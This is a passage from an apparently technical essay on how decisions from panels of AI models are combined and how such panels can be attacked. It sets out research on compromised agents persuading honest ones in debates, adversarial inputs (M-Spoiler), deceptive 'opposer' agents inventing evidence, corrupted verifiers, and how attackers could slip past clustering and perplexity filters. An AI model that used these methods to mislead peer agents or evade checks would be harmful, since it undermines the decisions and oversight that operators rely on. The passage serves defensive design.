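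Adding *y′* widens the gap between *y* and *x* from one point to two on the ballots of the two components that prefer *y*. This happens even though no component has changed how it ranks *x* against *y*, and *y′* had no chance of winning.

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test for such effects. Options are clones if no component ranks any other option between them. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other option wins.

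Instant runoff and Split Cycle both pass the clone test. Under instant runoff, in the example with three halls, the weakest version drops out and its vote transfers to another version, until one has three votes and beats "hold". Counting pairwise wins fails when there is a cycle, because each extra clone of an option that *x* beats gives *x* another win. Conitzer's lottery resists false voters but also fails the clone test, because putting two versions of "full" on the warehouse list raises their combined chance of winning from one third to one half.

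The protection applies to two versions of a plan only if they are clones, meaning that every component ranks them next to each other. If even one component ranks another plan between them, the protection is lost.

### The order of comparisons

A company that compares options two at a time gives power to whoever sets the order. In the earlier example, three components ranked the plans in a cycle, and "hold" won because it entered last. If the components voted sincerely, either of the other plans would also win by entering last.

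With four options, the order can even produce a result that every component considers worse than another option. Suppose there is a fourth plan, "cancel", which scraps the new software.

| Component | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| First | full, staged, hold, cancel |
| Second | staged, hold, cancel, full |
| Third | hold, cancel, full, staged |

The manager first puts "staged" against "hold", and "staged" wins. "Full" then beats "staged", and "cancel" beats "full", each by two votes to one. The company cancels the software, although all three components rank "hold" above "cancel".

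If one option beats every other, as "staged" does in the original warehouse case, the order does not change the result when the components vote sincerely. The company can check for such an option by asking each component for a full ranking and comparing every pair of options. If there is a cycle, the company needs a rule that does not depend on the order, such as Split Cycle.

The order of the options in a prompt can also matter. In one of Kohli's tests, all nine judges leaned towards the first of two answers, despite instructions not to. Showing each component the options in a different random order makes this bias harder for the prompt's writer to exploit.

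### Kedziora's instability theorem

The examples above might suggest that a better rule could avoid all such effects. Kedziora (2024), in *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles*, proves that it could not. The theorem adapts the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to models that give each option a score. It assumes that there are at least three options, that each model can rank them in any order, and that the ensemble does not always follow one particular model. Every such ensemble then violates at least one of these properties:

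- *Unanimity:* if every model scores *x* above *y*, the ensemble chooses *x* over *y*.
- *No change without a member's change:* the ensemble's choice between *x* and *y* stays the same unless at least one model changes its ranking of the two.
- *Consistency when the list changes:* adding or removing options that the ensemble would not choose does not affect its choice.

The proof assumes that an ensemble has all three properties and shows that it must follow a single model.

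1. The third property makes the ensemble's choices transitive. If it chooses *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, it also chooses *x* over *z*.
2. Start with every model scoring *x* above *y*, and reverse the models one at a time. By unanimity the ensemble chooses *x* at the start and *y* at the end, so at some point reversing one model changes the choice.
3. Place a third option, *z*, at suitable points in the models' rankings. The second property fixes the choice between *x* and *y*, unanimity fixes the choice between *y* and *z*, and transitivity then fixes the choice between *x* and *z*. The ensemble turns out to agree with the model from step 2, whatever the others prefer.
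4. Repeating this for the other pairs shows that the ensemble follows that model everywhere, which contradicts the assumption.

Averaging the scores violates the second property. In Kedziora's example, three models score three classes, and the ensemble picks the class with the highest average.

| | First model | Second model | Third model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
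| Class 2, first case | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.397 |
| Class 2, second case | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.403 |

Class 3 has the lowest average in both cases. Raising the first model's score for class 2 by 0.02 changes the ensemble's choice from class 1 to class 2, although no model's ranking changes. An attacker could make this change, and an operator who watches only the models' rankings would not notice it.

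Whether this is a fault depends on what the scores are for. A designer who averages them wants the strength of each model's judgement to matter, so a small change in strength must sometimes decide the result. The effect of duplicates under Borda and the order that led to "cancel" are harder to defend. Both violate the third property, because the winner depends on losing options.

The theorem still applies when the aggregation rule is trained. If the ensemble learns a weight for each model and several weights are positive, it is still a weighted average and violates the second property. A negative weight can violate unanimity. If one weight is positive and the rest are zero, the ensemble follows a single model.

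The theorem shows that unstable cases exist but not how often they occur. It does not apply to choices between two options, where a majority vote among an odd number of models has all three properties. Kedziora also proves an exception for large amounts of training data. If all the models come to rank the options in the same correct order, averaging their scores has all three properties. Because this stability comes from the models' agreement, a panel of identical copies is also stable, even when all of them are wrong.

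## Systems that read each other's answers, and models that write the final one

A quota or a median limits the damage from a compromised component because that component controls only its own report. This limit no longer holds if the components read one another's answers before they report, because a compromised component can then change the honest components' reports too. The rule counts a report changed by persuasion the same as one reached independently.

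### How reading undoes a guarantee

With a quota of three votes out of five, one compromised reviewer in the warehouse cannot force a release that the four honest reviewers oppose. But if the reviewers read one another's arguments before voting, the compromised one only has to persuade two of the other four. If each honest reviewer changes its vote with probability 0.2, independently of the others, at least two change in 18% of cases. If the probability is 0.4, at least two change in 52% of cases.

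The median fails in a similar way. Suppose reviewer A is compromised and reports a speed limit of 15 km/h, while the sincere reports of B to E are 10, 4, 5 and 7. The median is 7, and A cannot raise it further by changing its own report. Now let the reviewers exchange reports several times. After each exchange, every honest reviewer adopts the mean of the five numbers it has read, while A keeps reporting 15. After *k* exchanges, each honest reviewer reports

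$$15 - 8.5 \times 0.8^{k}.$$

| Exchanges | Honest reports | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 5, 7, 10 | 7 |
| 1 | all 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 3 | all 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 10 | all 14.1 | 14.1 |

After three exchanges, the median is higher than any honest reviewer's original number. With enough exchanges, it gets arbitrarily close to 15.

The damage depends on how the honest reviewers respond to what they read. If each adopted the median of the five numbers instead of the mean, all four would report 7 and A would gain nothing. If each averaged its own first number with the current mean, the median would settle at about 8.2. A programmer can build either response into a numerical procedure, but no instruction guarantees that a language model will weigh another model's argument in either way.

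A component with its own preferences also benefits from reading the other reports, because it no longer has to predict how the others will vote.

### Debate followed by a vote

In a debate, each component answers the question, reads some or all of the other answers and revises its own, usually over several rounds. The group then votes on the last set of answers.

Whether this beats an immediate vote depends on how often the debate corrects mistakes and how often it creates them. Let *P* be the probability that the first answers contain a correct majority. Let *a* be the probability that debate turns a correct majority into a wrong one, and *b* the probability that it turns a wrong majority into a correct one. Debate improves accuracy only if

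$$(1-P)\,b > P\,a.$$

For five independent reviewers that are each right 70% of the time, *P* is 84%, so *b* must be more than five times *a*. If one of the five always votes for the wrong answer, *P* falls to 65% and *b* only needs to be about twice *a*. But that reviewer can also argue for the wrong answer, which raises *a* and lowers *b*.

*Voting or Consensus?*, the 2025 comparison of decision procedures for debating agents, found that more rounds of discussion before a vote reduced accuracy. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found the same in groups of six agents that used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The agents answered 1,317 factual questions, and the study measured the share of their claims that were false and unsupported. Stopping after the first round amounts to an independent vote, because no agent has yet read another's answer.

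| Rounds | Accuracy | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 81.2% | 11.8% |
| 7 | 79.1% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 76.2% | 16.1% |

These groups were probably under attack, because their five-round results match those the paper gives elsewhere for attacked groups. The groups scored higher than a single agent (79.1%) when their members answered independently, but lower after ten rounds.

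In groups without an attack, the share of unsupported claims stayed at about 0.6% over five rounds. When one agent introduced false claims in the first round, the share rose from 8.2% to 14.6%. It rose most, from 8.9% to 16.4%, when the attacker corrupted the verifier that checks claims against outside evidence.

Jamshidi describes the spread with a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for a disease. It is the average number of further agents that adopt an unsupported claim from one agent, and the claim tends to spread when this number is above 1. The number is exactly 1 if a claim reaches five other agents and each adopts it with probability 0.2. If the claim reaches only two, each must adopt it with probability 0.5 to give the same number. Consistent with this, accuracy under attack was 84.2% when the agents formed a ring, 80.8% when every agent read every other, and 79.5% when a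 few well-connected agents passed on most of the answers.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. With two compromised agents and no defence, accuracy is 90.3% in one table and 81.7% in another. Both figures are higher than the 78% to 79% reported for one compromised agent, perhaps because the two agents together introduced fewer false claims.

### Attacking a debate through one known model

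An attacker may be able to steer a debate without controlling any component. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can alter the input and has a copy of just one model on the panel. An altered input may mislead this model at first but fail if another agent persuades it to change its answer. The paper's method, M-Spoiler, therefore looks for alterations that keep the known model on the wrong answer throughout a simulated debate with a stubborn opponent.

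In the main test, two agents had to classify a harmful request as harmful or safe. The attack succeeded if both agreed on "safe". The attacker knew Qwen2, a model with 7 billion parameters. The standard attack used for comparison did not simulate a debate.

| Other agent | Success of the standard attack | Success of M-Spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of Qwen2 | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3 | 72.9% | 96.5% |
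| Llama 2 | 25.7% | 57.6% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Guanaco | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Vicuna | 6.6% | 7.6% |

Without an attack, the agents wrongly agreed on "safe" at most 2.5% of the time. A second copy of the known model therefore gave almost no protection, and Llama 3 gave little more, even though it came from a different developer. The figures measure more than persuasion, because an altered input can also mislead any other agent that reads it. Most of the models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, but size alone did not help. The attack succeeded 89.6% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

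M-Spoiler succeeded less often as Liu and colleagues added agents, up to 100 copies of Llama 3 alongside the one model known to the attacker. This seems to conflict with Jamshidi's finding that accuracy under attack fell from 83.6% with three agents to 76.8% with twelve. The number of targets may explain the difference. A single misled agent has little weight among a hundred others, but Liu and colleagues also found that attacks sometimes grew stronger in larger groups when the proportion of targeted agents stayed the same. A company that adds reviewers should therefore not assume that an attacker will still reach only one of them.

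### Layered mixtures of models

A mixture of agents passes text through several layers of models. In a common arrangement, three models answer the question, three more read all those answers and write their own, and a final model reads the second set and writes the final answer. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested what happens when some of the first six models are deceptive.

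One task used 500 difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages. The final model could not see the passage. The honest agents had both the passage and the correct answer, and argued for that answer without stating it directly. The most harmful deceptive agents, called opposers, argued for a chosen wrong answer and against the correct one, and could invent their evidence. These are the results with Llama 3.1 70B as the final model:

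| Deceptive agents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.4% |
| One in the second layer | 87.8% |
| Three in the second layer | 64.2% |
| Three in the first layer | 23.2% |
| All six | 8.2% |
| Final model alone, without the passage | 46.2% |

With three opposers in the first layer, every text that the final model reads comes from an honest agent that already has the correct answer. Accuracy is still only 23.2%, because the honest agents carry the deceptive arguments into their own texts. Checking only the agents in the last layer would miss this attack.

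Opposers in the second layer did less damage because they read the honest first-layer answers, which made their own texts less deceptive. When the researchers made the opposers ignore those answers, they did more damage the closer they were to the final model.

A single opposer did the most damage when each agent saw only part of the passage, because no other agent could check the opposer's claims about its part. With Mixtral 8x22B as the final model, accuracy was 92.8% when all the agents were honest and 44.3% with one opposer in the second layer. Mixtral alone scored 37.9%. As a control, Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive agent's text, which also removed the information from its part of the passage. Across two final models and two kinds of deception, accuracy was 15 to 45 percentage points higher without the text. Most of the damage therefore came from the deception rather than the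 missing information.

This task favours the attacker because the final model has to choose between arguments it cannot check. A direct vote among the three second-layer agents would have withstood one opposer, since the other two already had the correct answer. In practice, however, honest reviewers do not start with the correct answer.

The second task was closer to normal use. The mixture answered 805 general questions, and a judge model compared each answer with one from GPT-4. After a correction for answer length, Llama 3.1 70B alone won 38.1% of these comparisons and the honest mixture won 49.2%. When the researchers made one strong agent in the second layer deceptive, the mixture's figure fell to 37.9%, which removed the benefit of using several models. A larger final model withstood deception better on the reading task but not on this one.

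### A representative that decides after reading its peers

The final model is harder to mislead if it can work on the question itself. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a representative agent the full question and five peers' answers, each with a one-sentence reason. The compromised peers all argued for the same wrong answer. All six agents used the same model.

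The table shows the representative's accuracy on social-science questions and on two sets of questions about gender. The text contains the answer in the clear set but not in the ambiguous set, where the correct answer is "unknown".

| Compromised peers | GPT-4o, social science | GPT-4o, gender, ambiguous | GPT-4o, gender, clear | Gemma 3 12B, gender, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers at all | 72.8% | 95.9% | 93.3% | 95.6% |
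| 0 of 5 | 75.0% | 97.4% | 93.5% | 95.6% |
| 1 of 5 | 75.0% | 97.8% | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 73.5% | 96.3% | 91.0% | 95.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 66.0% | 82.7% | 65.9% | 81.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 54.5% | 38.3% | 49.7% | 35.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 41.5% | 16.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% |

One or two compromised peers made little difference to these models, but three or more caused large losses. The pattern was similar when the representative was o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. On the ambiguous gender questions, its accuracy fell from 97.5% with honest peers to 48.1% with four compromised ones.

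Ko and colleagues did not test a plain vote, but its result can be worked out for three of their scenarios. When at least three of the five peers name the same wrong answer, a vote among them is always wrong. GPT-4o was still right in 66% of the social-science cases with three compromised peers, because it could also judge the question itself. A representative can therefore do better than a vote when most of the panel is compromised. But GPT-4o would have done better still by ignoring its peers in those cases, since reading their answers lowered its accuracy by about 7 percentage points. When all five peers were honest, reading their answers raised its accuracy by about 2 points.

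The quality of the arguments also mattered. With three compromised peers, a representative based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult academic questions, when those peers used the same model, and 22.6% when they used the 14-billion-parameter version. In one case, a single peer using the larger model changed the representative's answer even though the other four peers were right and would have won a vote.

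Longer arguments made a lone compromised peer more effective. When the peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, the larger Qwen model lost about 10 percentage points on the clear questions and almost nothing on the ambiguous ones. The smaller model lost 3 to 4 points on both.

The researchers also told the compromised peers to stress their expertise, use formal logic or appeal to emotion. These tactics lowered the larger model's accuracy by up to 7 points on the ambiguous questions, but had no effect on the clear ones and did not strengthen the attack on the smaller model. A rule that bans emotional language would therefore not solve most of the problem.

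### Defences for a synthesiser

Wolf and colleagues tried four defences against the single opposer that had cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout and vote | The final model answers from different subsets of the three texts, and the most common answer wins | 61% |
| Cluster and prompt | Software sorts the texts into two groups by similarity and tells the final model which text is in which group | 55% |
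| Cluster and filter | As above, but the software discards the smaller group | 82% |
| Dropout and cluster | The final model answers from different subsets, the software discards the smaller group of answers, and the final model reads the rest | 80% |

Dropout and vote may have done poorly because each of the three texts appears in four of the seven non-empty subsets. If the final model follows the deceptive text whenever it sees it, the wrong answer wins by four votes to three.

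The two methods that discard a group also restored the full benefit of the mixture on the general questions. However, they assume that the deceptive text is in the minority and looks different from the honest ones. With three texts, the smaller group normally contains a single text, so filtering discards an honest text when there is no attacker. If two deceptive agents gave similar answers, the filter would discard the only honest answer. The main tests used a single deceptive agent with no instructions for avoiding the defence. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to write a text that resembles the honest ones in everything but the conclusion.

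Liu and colleagues tested two defences against M-Spoiler. One had each agent check its own answer before the debate, which only partly reduced the attack's success. The other rejected inputs to which a language model assigns low probability. This filter worked against attacks that add strange-looking text but largely failed against a method that produces natural-looking text, which an attacker who knows about the filter can use instead.

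Jamshidi used outside checks on each claim, gave unreliable agents less weight and excluded the worst ones. Over five rounds of debate, this raised accuracy under attack from 81.2% to 86.7%. Stopping after the first round gave 86.4% without any defence, so skipping the debate provided most of the benefit.

The outside checks also give attackers a new target. When Jamshidi randomly altered 30% of the verifier's decisions, accuracy fell to 79.8%, lower than with no defence. In a separate test, an attacker biased the verifier towards accepting false claims, and the defended group scored 81% to 82%. That attack targets part of the defence but follows a fixed plan. An attacker who could choose which decisions to corrupt would probably do more damage than random errors.

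A designer can get a firmer guarantee by keeping the reports in separate groups. In the warehouse, the company could run the synthesiser on the reports from A and B, again on those from C and D, and once more on E's report, then take a majority vote on the three recommended plans. One compromised reviewer can change only one of the three recommendations, however persuasive its report is, so the attack fails if the other two agree. However, no run would include both a braking fault found by A and a sensor fault found by C, and a vote of three tolerates only one compromised reviewer, while a direct vote of five tolerates two. The method also gives no protection against a compromised synthesiser, which would affect all three runs.

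### Choosing what the components may read

A company can block some of these attacks by restricting what each component receives, but every restriction also removes information that could have improved the decision.

| Choice | Information lost | Tested against an attacker who knew of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Count sealed first answers | Corrections that a debate would have produced | No, but the attacker's knowledge does not weaken the limit |
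| Hide names, confidence and the number of peers who agree | Which components are reliable, how sure they are and how much support an answer has | No |
| Limit the length of arguments | Detailed evidence and long chains of reasoning | No |
| Vote on fixed answers instead of writing a new one | Answers that combine the best parts of several reports | No, but the limit holds if nobody reads the others first |
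| Discard the texts least like the rest | Correct minority answers | No |
| Check claims against outside evidence | True claims for which the verifier finds no evidence | Partly: one attack corrupted the verifier |

Sealing the first answers gives the strongest protection against persuasion. Each component submits its answer before it reads any other, and the company applies its quota or median to those answers. This does not protect against errors that the models share, or against a planted comment in the source file that every component reads. Sealed answers can also help before a debate. In *Voting or Consensus?*, results improved by up to 3.3% when every agent drafted its own answer first, although those agents were all honest.

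Hiding the peers' names gives only limited protection. Ko and colleagues labelled the peers only by number and shuffled their order, yet the representative still followed large majorities and was more easily misled by more capable models. Hiding the size of the majority would require a further step, such as showing each different answer once with a single argument for it. This would weaken an attacker who controls many components but strengthen one who controls only one.

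Stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In one of Jamshidi's tables, answers with "high" confidence were right 76% of the time, compared with 87% for "medium" and 96% for "very high". A compromised component can also state any level of confidence, so hiding these statements may lose little useful information.

A length limit would remove the advantage a lone attacker gains from a long argument. It would not stop several attackers who agree, since the compromised peers in the table above wrote only one sentence each. The limit would also hinder a reviewer that needs several paragraphs to explain a real fault.

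Voting suits a choice among fixed answers such as "full", "staged" or "hold", but not a task such as listing faults or writing new safety instructions, where two correct texts may share hardly any wording. For those tasks, the company can let the synthesiser write the text but decide on release by a separate, sealed vote.

The company can also keep debate for the cases where it is most useful by holding a sealed vote, letting the reviewers debate and vote again, and releasing the software only if both votes pass. A compromised reviewer could not then force a release by persuading the others, because their earlier sealed votes would still count. It could still block a good release by persuading enough of them to change their minds, and the company would lose good releases that the reviewers would have approved only after a debate.

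## When all the systems want to reach the same target

A panel can miss a goal that all its components are trying to reach, even if none of them lies and nobody attacks the panel. This can happen when each component has a good plan but the aggregation rule combines parts of different plans.

Little published work addresses this problem directly. The closest research covers single agents that aim at a target, voters with a common goal, and people who hand a joint task to programs. Worked examples below without a cited source are original derivations, not published or experimental results.

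### Two plans that both reach ten

Suppose the warehouse company's target is to have the new steering software on exactly ten carts by the end of tomorrow night. Ending with fewer is an undershoot. Component A proposes installing it on ten carts tonight and none tomorrow, and Component B proposes the reverse. The company combines the two proposals separately for each night, and neither component revises its plan in between.

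| Rule for each night | Tonight | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower proposal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher proposal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Fresh draw between A and B | 0 or 10 | 0 or 10 | 0 (25%), 10 (50%) or 20 (25%) |

A cautious company might well take the lower number, which here results in no installations. The fresh draw averages ten carts, so an operator who monitors only the average would not notice that half the runs miss the target.

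Taking the mean for each night meets the target because if every plan totals ten installations, so does their average. The nightly medians may not add up to ten. If there are three nights and three components, and each component proposes doing all the work on a different night, two of the three proposals are zero every night, so the median installs nothing. Medians produce the same inconsistency for linked quantities such as productivity, employment and GDP. With only two nights and an odd number of components, the medians do add up to ten, because the component with the middle number for tonight also has the middle number for tomorrow.

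### A repair and its limits

The company can prevent these failures by changing two things. Each night, the rule adopts one component's proposed action whole. Before the next decision, all the components make new plans from the actual result, using the same correct model of how actions affect the total. If nothing happens by chance, a target that is reachable at the start then stays reachable:

1. At least one plan leads from the current situation to the target, so each component proposes the first action of some such plan.
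2. The rule adopts one of these actions. Because the model is correct, the result is exactly what that component predicted.
3. The rest of that component's plan still leads to the target. The others may prefer different plans, but they can all find one.
4. At the last decision, every proposed action completes the target, so the rule can adopt any of them.

In the example, if the company adopts A's ten carts tonight, both components propose zero tomorrow. If it adopts B's zero, both propose ten. Even the cautious rule now works, because the lower of two numbers is always one of the components' proposals. The same is true of the median of an odd number of proposals.

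The argument holds however the rule selects a proposal, but only if every component aims at the target. If a compromised component proposes twenty carts tonight and the rule adopts that proposal, no later plan can bring the total back to ten unless the company can remove the software.

The repair can also fail when the rule combines parts of different actions. Suppose each technician updates one cart per hour. A proposes ten technicians for one hour, and B proposes one technician for ten hours, so both would update ten carts. Taking the lower number for each part gives one technician for one hour, which updates one cart. Taking the mean of each part gives 5.5 technicians for 5.5 hours, which updates about 30 carts. On the last night, the components cannot correct either result.

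Averaging whole actions is no safer when half an action has less than half the effect. Suppose the installer needs eight unbroken hours to update the ten carts, and the company has only eight hours of machine time left. A proposes running it for eight hours tonight, and B proposes eight hours tomorrow. Averaging gives four hours tonight, which updates nothing and leaves too little time for a full run. The systems then can't reach the target even if they make new plans.

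Differences between the components' models can cause a failure that neither component would have caused alone. For example, A's model includes a way to install the software by cable, which requires laying cables tonight. B's model includes only the wireless method, which requires setting up a transmitter tonight. If the company adopts A's action tonight and B's tomorrow, the installation fails because B has no transmitter and its model does not include how to use the cables.

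The repair still works when outcomes depend partly on chance, but it can't guarantee that the panel reaches the target. If all the components use the same correct model and propose actions that give the highest possible probability of reaching the target, adopting any one of these actions preserves that probability, so the panel will miss no more often than its best component would.

### Agents that aim for a range

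SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs agents that try to bring a quantity into a desired range, called an aspiration, instead of making it as large as possible. One of its examples is a climate-managing system that should keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. The approach is meant to avoid the extreme actions that an agent may take when told to maximise a slightly wrong measure. The project distinguishes this approach from satisficing, in which an agent still treats more as better but stops once it has enough.

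*Aspiration-Based Designs 2: Formal Framework, Basic Algorithm*, a post on the project's method, describes an agent that tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it can still achieve, both overall and after each possible action.
2. It selects one action that leads to at most the desired total and another that leads to at least that total.
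3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average come out right.
4. After seeing the result, it sets a new aspiration at the corresponding point in the new range.

In the post's example, an agent wants 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home or walk to a market that sells packs of three. If it considers only staying at home and buying one pack, it goes to the market with probability 5/6, because 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. The post proves that the expected total equals the aspiration if the agent's model is correct and the aspiration lies within the achievable range.

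This guarantee covers only the average. A footnote in the post describes an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and aspires to one in total. The algorithm tosses a coin each day, so the agent ends up with no apples a quarter of the time, one half the time and two a quarter of the time. A single agent with a correct model therefore produces the same pattern as the fresh draw between A and B.

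The post does not prove anything about panels. It mentions that an agent could treat a collaborating agent as part of its environment, but the first agent's model would then have to predict what the other will do. On a panel, the model would also have to include the aggregation rule. If an agent assumes its own proposal will take effect, its model is wrong and the theorem no longer applies to it.

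In the two-day example, suppose two such agents toss their coins independently, and the company buys the lower of the two proposed amounts. It buys an apple only if both coins favour buying, which has a one-in-four chance each day. The expected total falls from 1 to 0.5, and the company ends with no apples (3/4)², or about 56%, of the time. Adopting a whole action does not help here, because the agents never aimed to reach one apple for certain. If the company instead picked one agent at random each day before seeing the proposals, the average would return to 1, but the company would still end with no apples a quarter of the time.

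*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to several quantities at once, such as the number of items bought and their total cost. One of these quantities can be the probability of an event, so the company could ask for at least a 95% chance of ending with exactly ten carts, instead of an average of ten. If it asked for certainty, the agents would have to propose only actions from plans that always succeed, and the repair would work for a panel of them too. The paper proves the guarantee only for one agent, in a finite setting where no situation recurs and the agent knows the probability of every outcome.

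### Voting with a common goal

Components that share a goal may still disagree because they have different evidence. Suppose all five warehouse reviewers share the goal of releasing the software if it is sound and holding it if it has a dangerous fault. The chance of a fault is 50%, and releasing faulty software is as bad as holding sound software. Each reviewer runs its own test, which raises an alarm 90% of the time if there is a fault and 40% of the time if there isn't. These probabilities come from an example in *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023).

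A quota vote between two options is strategyproof if each system knows which outcome it prefers. When the systems are reviewing software, the outcome each prefers depends on whether the software has a fault, and the other reviewers' votes contain information about that. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that a voter in this situation may have a reason to vote against its own evidence, even if every voter wants the same thing.

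The reason lies in when a vote matters. Under majority rule, one reviewer is pivotal only if the other four split two to two. If those four vote according to their tests, two of them have seen no alarm, which would be very unusual if there were a fault. A two-to-two split, together with the reviewer's own alarm, leaves only a 24% probability of a fault:

$$\frac{0.9^3 \times 0.1^2}{0.9^3 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4^3 \times 0.6^2} \approx 0.24.$$

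The reviewer should therefore vote to release despite its alarm. This helps the whole panel if only one reviewer does it.

| How the reviewers vote | Votes needed to hold | Faulty software held | Sound software released | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow their tests | 3 | 99% | 68% | 84% |
| One always votes to release, four follow their tests | 3 | 95% | 82% | 88% |
| Two always vote to release, three follow their tests | 3 | 73% | 94% | 83% |
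| All always vote to release | 3 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All follow their tests | 4 | 92% | 91% | 92% |

If the reviewers are copies of one model, they may all reason the same way and ignore their alarms. Each would make a sensible correction, assuming the others were not making it, so the panel would release every fault.

Requiring four votes to hold instead of three works better. A reviewer is then pivotal only when three of the other four vote to hold. In that case, the probability of a fault is 81% if the reviewer's own test raises an alarm and 24% if it doesn't, so following the test is also the best strategy. The company can find such a quota if it knows how often the tests raise false alarms, and it can tell the reviewers to report their test results instead of trying to correct for the rule.

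### Unanimity and the best joint strategy

Requiring every reviewer to approve a release gives reviewers a strong reason to ignore evidence against it, even though the rule seems the safest choice. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that when strategic voters decide under a unanimity rule, their error rate does not fall to zero as the group grows, whereas other quotas allow an equilibrium in which it does.

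Suppose each of five reviewers has independent evidence that is right 70% of the time, whether the software is safe or not. A reviewer with evidence of danger can change the decision only if the other four approve. If those four follow their evidence, their favourable findings outweigh the reviewer's unfavourable one and the software is 93% likely to be safe, so the reviewer approves too.

If every reviewer did this, their approvals would mean nothing. In the equilibrium where all use the same strategy, a reviewer with evidence of danger approves with some probability σ that makes it indifferent between approving and refusing:

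$$0.3\,(0.7 + 0.3\sigma)^4 = 0.7\,(0.3 + 0.7\sigma)^4.$$

The left side is proportional to the chance that the software is safe and the other four approve, and the right side to the chance that it is dangerous and they approve. The solution is σ ≈ 0.58.

| Voting under unanimity | Dangerous software released | Safe software held | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow their evidence | 0.2% | 83% | 58% |
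| Equilibrium | 18% | 49% | 67% |

Strategic voting raises average accuracy, but it removes most of the protection the company wanted from unanimity. Adding reviewers raises the share of dangerous software released towards 23%. If the reviewers considered a dangerous release much worse than a delay, they would ignore bad evidence less often.

The economist Andrew McLennan replied in 1998 that strategic behaviour need not harm a group with a common goal. In such a group, any change of vote that improves one component's expected result improves everyone's. No such change can improve on the joint strategy that gives the group its best possible expected result, so that strategy is always an equilibrium.

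McLennan's argument does not show that the components will find this equilibrium, or that a poor rule will give good results. If approval requires unanimity, no joint strategy for the five 70% reviewers is more than 70% accurate. They can reach 70% if one reviewer follows its evidence and the other four always approve. Under majority rule, they reach 84% if all five follow their evidence. The strategy for unanimity also requires one reviewer to behave differently from the rest, which identical copies with identical instructions are unlikely to arrange by themselves.

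### Coalitions and polls

A coalition may still be able to do better in an equilibrium where no single component can gain by changing its behavior alone. Han and colleagues give an example with three voters. One always wants to accept a proposal, another always wants to reject it, and the third wants the decision to match the facts. If the first two vote for their fixed preferences, the third decides alone. When the two possible states are equally likely and each voter's evidence is right 70% of the time, the decision is also right 70% of the time. If all three voted according to their evidence, it would be right 78% of the time. The third voter would gain, and the other two would lose nothing because the overall chance of acceptance would still be one half.

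Han and colleagues prove that coalitions are beneficial in large groups. They compare the group's decision with the one that a majority would choose if it knew the facts. If the probability that the two match approaches 1 as the group grows, the most that any coalition can gain by changing its votes approaches zero. Otherwise, there are always larger groups in which some coalition could gain by a fixed amount.

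These results guarantee little for a panel of five systems. If the systems value a right decision at 1 and a wrong one at 0, the proof limits a coalition's gain to 4(1 − *A*), where *A* is the probability of a right decision. For five independent systems that are each right 70% of the time, the limit is 4 × 0.163 = 0.65, which rules out very little on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof also assumes that the systems' evidence is independent once the facts are fixed, and copies of one model violate that assumption.

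A poll before the vote can help the components coordinate. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues tested this in *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) with groups of 40 agents that voted on whether to hire a candidate. Five agents always wanted to hire and three never did. The other 32 wanted to hire only if the candidate was qualified, and each of them had a good or bad impression of the candidate. In the difficult setting, the chance of a good impression was 80% for a qualified candidate and 60% for an unqualified one, so a majority of good impressions was poor evidence that the candidate was qualified. The researchers ran 50 votes for each setting.

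| Model and information | Right decision without a poll | Right decision with a poll |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, exact probabilities | 56% | 88% |
| DeepSeek R1, vague description | 52% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, exact probabilities | 50% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, vague description | 52% | 50% |

Both models are now old, but the difference suggests that a poll helps only if the components can interpret its result. If the 32 agents vote in the poll according to their impressions, hiring is the better choice only when at least 28 of the 40 votes are for it, well above a simple majority. GPT-4o did not benefit from seeing the count. When the chance of a good impression was 80% for a qualified candidate and 20% for an unqualified one, both models were right every time, with or without a poll.

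An attacker can also use a poll to influence honest agents. For an unqualified candidate, the expected count in favour is 5 + 32 × 0.6 = 24.2, which correctly points to rejection. If ten of the 32 agents are compromised and always vote to hire, the expected count rises to 28.2. The remaining honest agents would then often conclude that the candidate is qualified, even though the ten compromised agents and the five that always want to hire are not a majority.

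### Delegates that cannot change course

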